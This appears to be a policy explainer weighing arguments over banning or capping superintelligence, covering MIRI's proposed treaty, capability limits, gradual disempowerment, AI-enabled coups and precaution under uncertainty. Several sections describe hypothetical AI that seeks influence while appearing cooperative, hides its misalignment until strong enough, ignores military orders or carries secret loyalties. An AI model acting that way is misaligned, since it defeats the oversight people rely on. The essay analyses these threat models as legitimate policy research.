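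Both the premise that there is no second try and Carlsmith's point about dangerous inputs rest on the worry that an AI's good behaviour when it can't take over may reveal little about what it would do when it can. MIRI thinks the first real test would come when it was too late to correct a failure.

The objection is that people may have years to study AIs that are nearly that powerful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* thinks three years of work on AIs near human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. The commenter says the important choice is then between improving the odds during those years and trying to bring about a pause.

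Cutting MIRI's 90% estimate to a third would leave 30%, which wouldn't remove the case for a halt. The same reduction would matter much more to someone who started at 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly disagree with the last two premises, because they expect people to contain misaligned AI and to learn from early failures.

### Calls for a halt on other grounds

Many people who want to stop superintelligence don't base their case on AI wanting things. On October 22, 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a short statement whose supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since gathered 71,390 signatures, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It defines superintelligence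 purely by ability, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The introduction to the statement lists several concerns, and most of them could come true without any AI having goals.

| Concern in the statement | Could it happen if AI had no goals? |
|---|---|
| Economic obsolescence | Yes, if employers replaced people with cheaper software |
| Disempowerment | Yes, if people gradually left important decisions to AI |
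| Loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity | Yes, if a government used AI to watch and punish its citizens |
| Loss of control | Partly. People can lose control of something they don't understand, but it would not resist them |
| National security risks | Yes, if a rival state or terrorist group used AI as a weapon |
| Human extinction | Much less likely, though someone might use AI to make an exceptionally lethal pathogen |

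Concerns that don't depend on AI having goals are weaker reasons for banning superintelligence in particular. A government can spy on its citizens with AI that is nowhere near superintelligent, which the ban would leave legal. Workers could lose their jobs to AI that is only as good as they are. These concerns do support a ban if each becomes much worse as AI becomes more capable, but they don't by themselves explain why the line should be at superintelligence. The risk of extinction is a reason to draw the line there, and it is the concern that depends most on AI having goals.

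The statement says governments shouldn't lift the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Better alignment research could help meet the first condition, but it would do little to meet the second if the public objected to superintelligence because of jobs or dignity. The prohibition would then stay in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

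In *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), who also speaks for the Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody has to treat AGI as inevitable. His later essay, *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to the people who built them. This argument is again about AI that acts for itself. If the AI did give its builders power, the concern would be how they used it.

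The idea reached the US Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a new federal department (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The pause would last until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But Barrett reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) that the ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

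A permanent ban needs a different justification from a conditional one. If the only problem were that developers can't yet choose an AI's goals, a ban would no longer be justified once they could. Someone who wants a permanent ban must either think that alignment will never be reliable enough or object to superintelligence even when it does what people ask.

On the day of the announcement, Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). That advice makes the most sense if a later failure might be impossible to correct. The next day, Aguirre welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. The calls continued into late November, when Common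 Dreams reported a new round in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), after Meta's chief executive warned that superintelligence was arriving.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would restrict

MIRI has worked out in some detail what a halt might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how many calculations an AI training run could use and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using current AI that is safe. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the agreement covers how each could verify the other's compliance.

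Yudkowsky and Soares offer an illustrative treaty text in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They admit that they are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for their proposed agreement: extinction caused by misaligned AI, instability between states, and misuse. Only misalignment requires AI to have goals. We can therefore ask which parts of the agreement would still be worth having if researchers somehow proved that superintelligence would never pursue its own goals.

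Verification would still be useful if AI systems didn't want anything, because any arms-control agreement between rivals needs it. The "off switch" that MIRI describes in "The Problem", a system for tracking hardware and shutting down AI projects quickly, would still be useful too. MIRI suggests that governments could also use it against smaller accidents, such as AIs that get stuck in a loop with one another and slow down the internet.

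The limits on training would be harder to defend if a superintelligence had no goals. They would still keep a powerful tool from terrorists, and they might stop one state from gaining a frightening lead over another. But such a system might cure diseases for anyone who asked, so a permanent limit would sacrifice a great deal of good. Governments would have more reason to let a few well-guarded laboratories build it and to regulate how people used it. The restrictions on research would also be harder to defend, since they mainly stop better methods from making the training limits easy to get around.

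The requirement that the United States and China also stop is the part of the case that depends most on AI goals. MIRI argues that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. If misuse by terrorists were the only worry, the two countries could keep superintelligence for themselves and deny it to everyone else, much as the nuclear nonproliferation treaty recognises five states that already had the bomb. Fear of each other might still lead them to accept equal limits, as it has with missiles. But those limits could be quite high, and each side would be tempted to cheat because winning the race would still have value.

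### Limits on how far AI can exceed people

In late 2026, the leaders of two AI companies proposed limits that stop short of a halt. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested a measure that companies could share.

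Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means, roughly, that the model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Companies usually track its logarithm, which they call loss.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a policy proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes it in two principles. Laboratories should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. A laboratory should also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't say where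 that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. This is a large gap, because Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

OpenAI's reason for limiting superintelligence is different from MIRI's. The company writes that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). It would therefore keep a limit even if developers could choose an AI's goals exactly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* bases the limit on human empowerment and individual agency, which is close to Narayanan's reason for regulating fully automated AI research.

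A limit relative to human ability also suits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than a fixed cap. If they are right that people with AI will keep up in most areas, the limit will rarely prevent anything, but it will prevent a lot if the superintelligence camp is right. The two sides could therefore agree on the rule in principle, although they would first have to agree on how to measure the gap between AI and human ability.

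On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and says that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan's reason is uncertainty about alignment, so this proposal depends more than OpenAI's on what AI might do by itself.

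Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after it has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks such as writing software. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning.

This matters a great deal if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about why AIs come to want things. They attribute it to training on hard tasks, and their example of a model that became more tenacious is OpenAI's o1, which the company trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone would not restrict that kind of training, and might even encourage it.

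## What to do about AI with its own goals that arrives slowly

Each camp's main scenario combines a view of AI's goals with a view of how fast it arrives. Many who expect superintelligence picture AI that has its own goals and far surpasses human ability within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor picture a tool that takes decades to change society. But AI with goals nobody intended could arrive slowly, and perfectly obedient AI could arrive fast. Considering these cases separately helps show which policies depend on AI's goals and which depend on its speed.

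| | AI becomes powerful within a year or two | AI becomes powerful over decades |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals nobody intended | Danger: AI takes over before people can respond. Policies: a halt, or a cap on capability agreed beforehand | Danger: AI gains influence bit by bit until people can't take it back. Policies: alignment research, incident reporting, limits on delegated authority, resilience, agreed triggers for stronger action |
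| AI does what its owners ask | Danger: a small group uses AI to seize power. Policies: oversight of AI companies and armed forces, shared access, checks for secret loyalties | Danger: institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Policies: taxes on AI, stronger democratic rights, human oversight of important decisions, measures of human influence |

A cap on capability could reduce all four dangers, since AI can't replace soldiers or officials if it can't do their jobs. A cap is easiest to justify if AI arrives quickly and is hostile, because people would then have no chance to correct a mistake.

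### Losing control without a sudden takeover

In a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the slow version of AI catastrophe in two parts, which he called going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang". He thought catastrophe would probably not come from a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario happens because trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes, but not the crimes nobody reports. An AI told to lower the number of reported crimes might prevent some crimes, but it might also discourage reports by making people feel safe or making it difficult to complain. At first, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects the system to eventually become too complicated for people to correct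 without AI, which will also be pursuing something measurable. By then, in his scenario, companies profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and advisers convince investors that their money is doing good. People really would be getting richer for a while, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

Unlike the AI described so far, which pursues targets that people gave it, the AI in Christiano's "bang" scenario has a goal nobody chose. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well, because doing good work would gain it more influence. Favoring systems that seem nice wouldn't remove the problem, since seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence. These systems might be useful for years, until a war or a serious cyberattack made some of them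 fail. As the failures spread, the others would no longer gain anything by cooperating. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce AIs that seek influence. One reason for hope is that developers improve systems gradually, so they may get one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Influential AIs also might not welcome a collapse, since they would have the most to lose. People don't worry that every head of government will launch a coup on the same day, which is a good objection to the idea that AIs would betray people together. The objection is weaker if thousands of systems are copies of one model, because they could all fail in the same way without coordinating.

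Christiano thinks faster progress would make both problems worse. With a fast enough takeoff, they would happen inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world, and far fewer people would be able to notice.

### What gradual arrival buys

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of how correction can work. Share prices suddenly plunged, and automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far. If AI arrives slowly, governments may get many chances to make corrections like this, each before the stakes rise further.

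Extra years could give governments a much better chance of seeing a warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 20% chance of an AI failure serious enough to make governments act. They would probably get no warning in one year, but the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. However, Christiano points out that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one. If quick repairs cut the yearly chance to 2%, the chance of a warning within ten years would fall to about 18%. That would be good news only if the repairs had fixed the underlying problem rather than hidden it.

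Some failures may never produce an obvious incident. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about what harm social media has done. The whimper scenario would be much more like social media, so it could continue for decades without an obvious incident. A deceptively aligned system would also avoid causing any warning incidents until it was strong enough.

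People may depend on AI too much to correct it, even when they know that something is wrong. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI system could stop them from undoing the change. Competition makes it harder to turn back before then, because in Christiano's story a country that slowed down alone would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

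### Policies for the slow case

Alignment research is more valuable if AI arrives slowly, because researchers can study many generations of systems and apply what they learn from each one to the next. But the research has to include ways of finding out what a system is trying to do, as well as how it behaves.

Incident reporting should cover small failures and near misses, as it does in aviation. When a company fixes a fault and publishes the cause, others can fix the same fault before it causes an accident. Reports would help less with a gradual failure in which each system might be hitting its target. To detect that, governments would need independent measures that no AI has an incentive to improve, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime.

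Limits on delegated authority address dependence on AI. Before letting AI run part of the tax system, a government could ask what would happen if every copy of the model failed on the same day, and whether officials could take the work back. A hospital could regularly practise working without AI, much as it tests its backup generators. Christiano warns that large-scale efforts to reduce dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive, and the cost will rise as staff forget how to do the work themselves.

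The last policy is to agree in advance on what would justify stronger action. Christiano expects no single moment when everyone accepts that things have gone wrong, so governments that wait for one may wait too long. A trigger could be an auditor's finding that a widely used model has been concealing a goal, or that an essential service can no longer run without AI. The agreed response might be to stop giving that model new permissions, or in a worse case to stop training more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor already want governments to be readier to change course, and triggers would make that advice more specific. The largest countries would have to agree on the triggers together to overcome competition.

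If AI with its own goals is decades away, the case for halting now is weaker, because a halt would give up years of research on systems that people can still correct. But governments would need to be able to halt development later, and MIRI's proposed off switch could take a long time to build.

### A danger that is decades away

The AI Futures Project argues that even people who expect slow progress should prepare now. It couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when they think AI might stop being normal, so it guessed from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution, noting that electricity came 50 to 100 years after industrialisation, depending on how one dates them. The Project lists four problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance, and housing shortages in big cities. It accepts that preparation is less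 valuable when dangers are distant, because they are harder to foresee and early efforts may be wasted, but thinks preparation still has some value.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already given a reason not to look so far ahead. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but that "it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They expect to be better able to prepare for later changes once the world they describe has arrived.

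The Project's examples are all problems whose causes people understood fairly early. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance to it in 1945. By contrast, nobody in 1780 could have written useful rules for electrical wiring. AI seems to fall somewhere between these two cases. Nobody knows how the systems of 2070 will work, so detailed rules for them would probably be useless, but it is already clear that authority is easier to hand over than to take back.

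Waiting also works only if the warning comes early enough. If it takes 20 years to prepare and clear signs appear only five years before the danger, governments have to start 15 years before those signs. The horizon argument is therefore a strong reason to hold off on expensive restrictions designed for a particular future system, but a weak reason to delay slow, general work such as training inspectors or maintaining human skills. Narayanan and Kapoor support much of that general work anyway, and the Project calls them "maybe 75% allies".

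### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control slowly even if no AI had goals of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without them. People visibly influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have less visible influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share had stayed at around 60% for over a century.

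If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, this second kind of influence would disappear. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would shrink, so people would have less influence as customers. A government that got its money from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and it could police them without needing human officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues write that none of this needs "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". It could happen through what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes as the build-up of local and often rational delegations.

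Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

They compare AI-funded governments with rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and are better examples of countries where people live comfortably with little say in government. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a well-established democracy before it found any and has remained one. That supports the paper's main recommendation to pass the tax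 while governments still need their citizens.

Taxing AI and sharing out the money could also backfire because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people who lived on government payments would depend on a state that no longer needed them. They suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

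Narayanan and Kapoor share many of these worries. The systemic risks they list include inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic backsliding, and they consider these far more important than catastrophic risks if AI is normal. They also blame people and organisations who use AI to advance their own interests. Both sets of arguments shift the focus away from the model itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

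The two sides differ over how severe the harm could be. Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic risks are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect people to move on to work that AI doesn't yet do, so human labour would still be needed even if AI automated every job that exists today. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be the first technology that could take over the new jobs as well. They disagree about how much AI will be able to do, and neither side's answer depends on AI's goals.

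People might keep their jobs but have little influence over the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work no longer reflects their human members' values. Important work could then drift away from what people want while a person is still nominally in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to consist of supervising AI, but this is reassuring only if the supervisors make real decisions.

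### Would people let it happen?

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that people would be so passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* make things worse. People organise against technologies that threaten them, as the Luddites, English textile workers, did in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood's writers did in 2023. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals who are well placed to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions.

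This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but whether resistance would succeed is less clear. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will be most able to resist early on, when the danger is hardest to see.

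Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But he thinks the convincing disempowerment scenarios involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. If AI did what people asked, it could invest their money and warn them when they were losing influence.

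Owning something isn't always the same as controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Investment income also depends on the state continuing to protect property, and someone who could no longer earn a wage would have nothing to fall back on if that protection stopped. The monarchy's history shows that formal ownership can become empty, but not that this happens quietly, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

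If Davidson's objection is right, the slow danger from AI without its own goals is less separate from the other dangers than it seems. Preventing it would come down to alignment and to stopping small groups from taking too much power.

### A few people with obedient AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI could let a small group seize power. So far, anyone seizing a country has needed help from many others. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

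Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI might help a person or small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

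Speed makes the third route more dangerous because it can turn a small lead into a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that this happens if growth keeps accelerating, even when everyone follows the same path. In an invented example, one country is a year ahead of another on the same growth path. When both economies double every eight years, the leader's is about 9% larger. Once they double every year, it is twice as large. Fast progress also gives courts and legislatures less time to notice that the balance of power has changed.

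This argument applies even if AI has no goals of its own. Better alignment could even make a coup easier if it meant that AI did whatever its owner asked. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that military AI obey the law instead of one commander, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. These measures make sense even if AI is only a tool, and they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's dislike of concentrated power. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, where the danger of a coup is greatest, and they say it needs a separate analysis.

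*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe or a permanent loss of influence will follow. Anyone who predicts either outcome must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Davidson and colleagues explain this well for a single country. Dictators usually fall when the people they rely on desert them, but an AI army wouldn't desert. Their case is weaker for the whole world, because rival countries would still have their own AI. The 2026 paper also fairly warns that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe. However, giving a legislature and a supreme court the same AI as the president is much less risky than giving it to everyone.

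Such a coup would also be an opportunity for misaligned AI. The plotters would have to arm the AI, remove the people who might have restrained it, and then trust it to hand power back. Rules that keep any one person from commanding an automated army would therefore help whether the threat came from the person or the AI.

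## Uncertain risks and the limits of state power

Most of the stricter policies described so far would have a government stop people from doing something they want to do, such as buying chips, publishing a model or training a better one. People disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it may do that, so two people could agree about AI's goals and speed and still want different laws.

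### Asteroids and nuclear wars

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes uncertainty that research could resolve from uncertainty that it probably couldn't. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, so the 2% reflected gaps in their measurements, and further measurements settled the question. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty is mostly about events that haven't happened yet, and more research is unlikely to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true level is zero and the question might be settled by research. This definition covers YR4 but not nuclear war. They also consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because the case for it rests on assumptions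 about AI systems that may prove false.

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. It argues that someone with complete foreknowledge would give nuclear war, like AI catastrophe, a probability of 0% or 100%, and that forecasters without foreknowledge have no objective number for it. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. The Project accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree. It also points out that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's worries are speculative by the same test. For example, they fear that AI will erode social trust, but it might improve trust instead.

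A more modest distinction still holds despite these objections, because research can answer some questions much better than others, and this affects whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 2% chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of harm, while preventing it costs 5. Ignoring it costs 20 on average, so acting now is better. But if a study costing 1 would always give the right answer in time, the average cost would fall to 1.1, because the government would pay for prevention only when it was needed. If there were a 25% chance that the answer came too late, the average cost would rise to about 6, and acting at once would be better.

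Astronomers had seven years to study the asteroid YR4 before it could reach Earth. Nobody knows how long researchers have to study misalignment, and a deceptively aligned system, unlike an asteroid, would conceal its misalignment. Misalignment is speculative, which is a good reason to fund research, but it is a reason to wait only if the research is likely to finish before the danger arrives.

### Where a probability could come from

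Nobody can calculate a figure like that 2% for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: with a reference class, a precise model, or personal judgement. A reference class is a set of similar past events, such as the accidents car insurers use. Astronomers combine the first two methods to estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have only personal judgement for AI. They reject animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes because neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

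The resulting guesses vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Governments often compare policies by expected value, multiplying each outcome's probability by how good or bad it would be. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, so the decision would depend heavily on a number that nobody can defend. If the calculation also counts everyone who might ever be born, almost any risk above zero is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

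They also argue that track records can't show whose guess to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. On a mixture of common and rare events, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first was better. But a test made up only of rare events would need far fewer. If someone gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happened, that would be fairly strong evidence that the forecasts were too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has a set of past events that resembles an AI takeover.

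*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy, but deny that skill at forecasting milestones carries over to forecasting extinction.

One reader objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. The 2024 essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Someone could accept everything they say about probability and still reject that political principle.

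### Precaution when nobody knows

The AI Futures Project compares the dismissal of speculative risks to the early debate about COVID-19. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" saw the virus spreading quickly in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that very bad outcomes are rare and that predicting a pandemic required several unproven assumptions. The Project admits that other alarms proved false, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. It asks only that people who are very uncertain not act as if they were certain of safety.

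Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite assume that AI is safe, since they want governments to adopt policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. But they would rule out restrictions on AI development until someone justifies them, and for those policies the result is much the same as assuming safety. COVID-19 is an imperfect comparison for AI risk because pandemics had happened before and officials could count the cases.

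Lawyers call the Project's view the precautionary principle. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that when harm could be irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason for governments to postpone prevention. They consider this a general principle of international law and think that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk. They say people generally agree that the risk is above zero, a claim Narayanan and Kapoor question. Even if the duty exists, a state might meet it with compulsory testing, which is far less restrictive than a halt.

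The Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on two legal scholars, Marchant and Stevens, who argue that precaution suits AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before people use a system. They think making companies liable for harm works better, though it also has problems. Their argument is good for harms like biased hiring software but poor for extinction, because liability requires someone to survive and bring a claim.

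*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses whether to protect AI that might be sentient, but its philosophical objection to relying on the precautionary principle also applies to a worldwide halt. The principle calls for action once a risk passes some threshold of probability, so people can't apply it with confidence if they are too uncertain to say whether the risk passes that threshold. The paper also notes that the principle requires only relatively cheap measures, and a worldwide halt would be very expensive.

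Another approach uses no threshold. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a choice between an option whose consequences people understand and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation based only on known risks will make the second option look better than it is. The first option is better if its advantage in unforeseen outcomes, multiplied by the weight given to those outcomes, exceeds the second option's weighted advantage in foreseen ones. Suppose the weight is 0.1, the first option's advantage in unforeseen outcomes is 50, and the second option's weighted advantage is 3. The first option is then better, by 5 to 3. If the first option could also have nasty surprises, its advantage might fall to 20, and it would be worse, by 2 to 3.

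The paper applies this to climate policy, where cutting emissions looks like the safe option. With AI, the safe option is much less clear, because a worldwide halt would need institutions that nobody has tried to run.

### Freedom and justification

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy has to justify its use of power, so it shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for better defences needs less justification than a compulsory licence because it doesn't restrict anyone in the same way. They saw this concern in the fight over California's AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority because its reasons wouldn't convince anyone who didn't share the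 bill's unstated premises.

The AI Futures Project asks whether rules to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would meet the same standard. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that discrimination has a long record that sceptics can examine. This answer would make the standard easier to defend, since a rule against acting on any belief that reasonable people reject would block many ordinary laws.

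The standard also looks different to people who think AI could kill them. They never agreed to the risk, and they could say that companies are imposing it on them because of a controversial belief that AI is safe enough. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as a nuclear power company's or an airline's, and have a neutral third party check it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

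### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan try to define the "extraordinary" regulation that Derek Thompson supports. They suggest that a policy is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these factors a policy involves, the stronger its justification has to be. A policy is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive one would work.

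| | Based on anticipated harm? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on chips | Mostly | Yes, including chipmakers and harmless foreign buyers | Not if officials apply published rules under existing law |
| Licence for each model release | Yes, unless tests have found a specific danger | Yes for misuse, less clearly for misalignment | Not if a legislature creates the system |
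| Treaty-based halt | Yes | Yes, including researchers and chip users whose work is harmless | Not if legislatures approve the treaty |

Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls modest, although the controls have two of the three features. A halt is by far the most sweeping of these policies, but it might go through a more democratic process than an export control does. The test therefore also needs to cover how much freedom a policy takes away and for how long.

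AI's goals matter to the second factor. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about misuse, in which a criminal does the harm and the AI company only made the tool. If a model causes harm while pursuing its own goals, the company built what caused the harm. Someone who expects misalignment will therefore find restrictions on AI developers less extraordinary, but not restrictions on everyone who uses a chip.

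The following month, a US government order came close to having all three features. On June 12, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government published neither the order nor its reasons. It probably used a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power over chip exports to China, but never so broadly. DW reported that the department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

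The same law could therefore be used for both a modest chip control and something close to a veto over a model's release, which gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's slippery-slope warning. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported objections from both advocates and opponents of AI regulation. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted. It told reporters that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law (WDIV, 2026).

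The episode also counts against simply refusing to create a licensing system. According to Just Security, one-off private orders may be the government's only option unless it considers broader safety rules. A licensing law would give officials more formal power, but it could also require them to publish their standards and explain their decisions.

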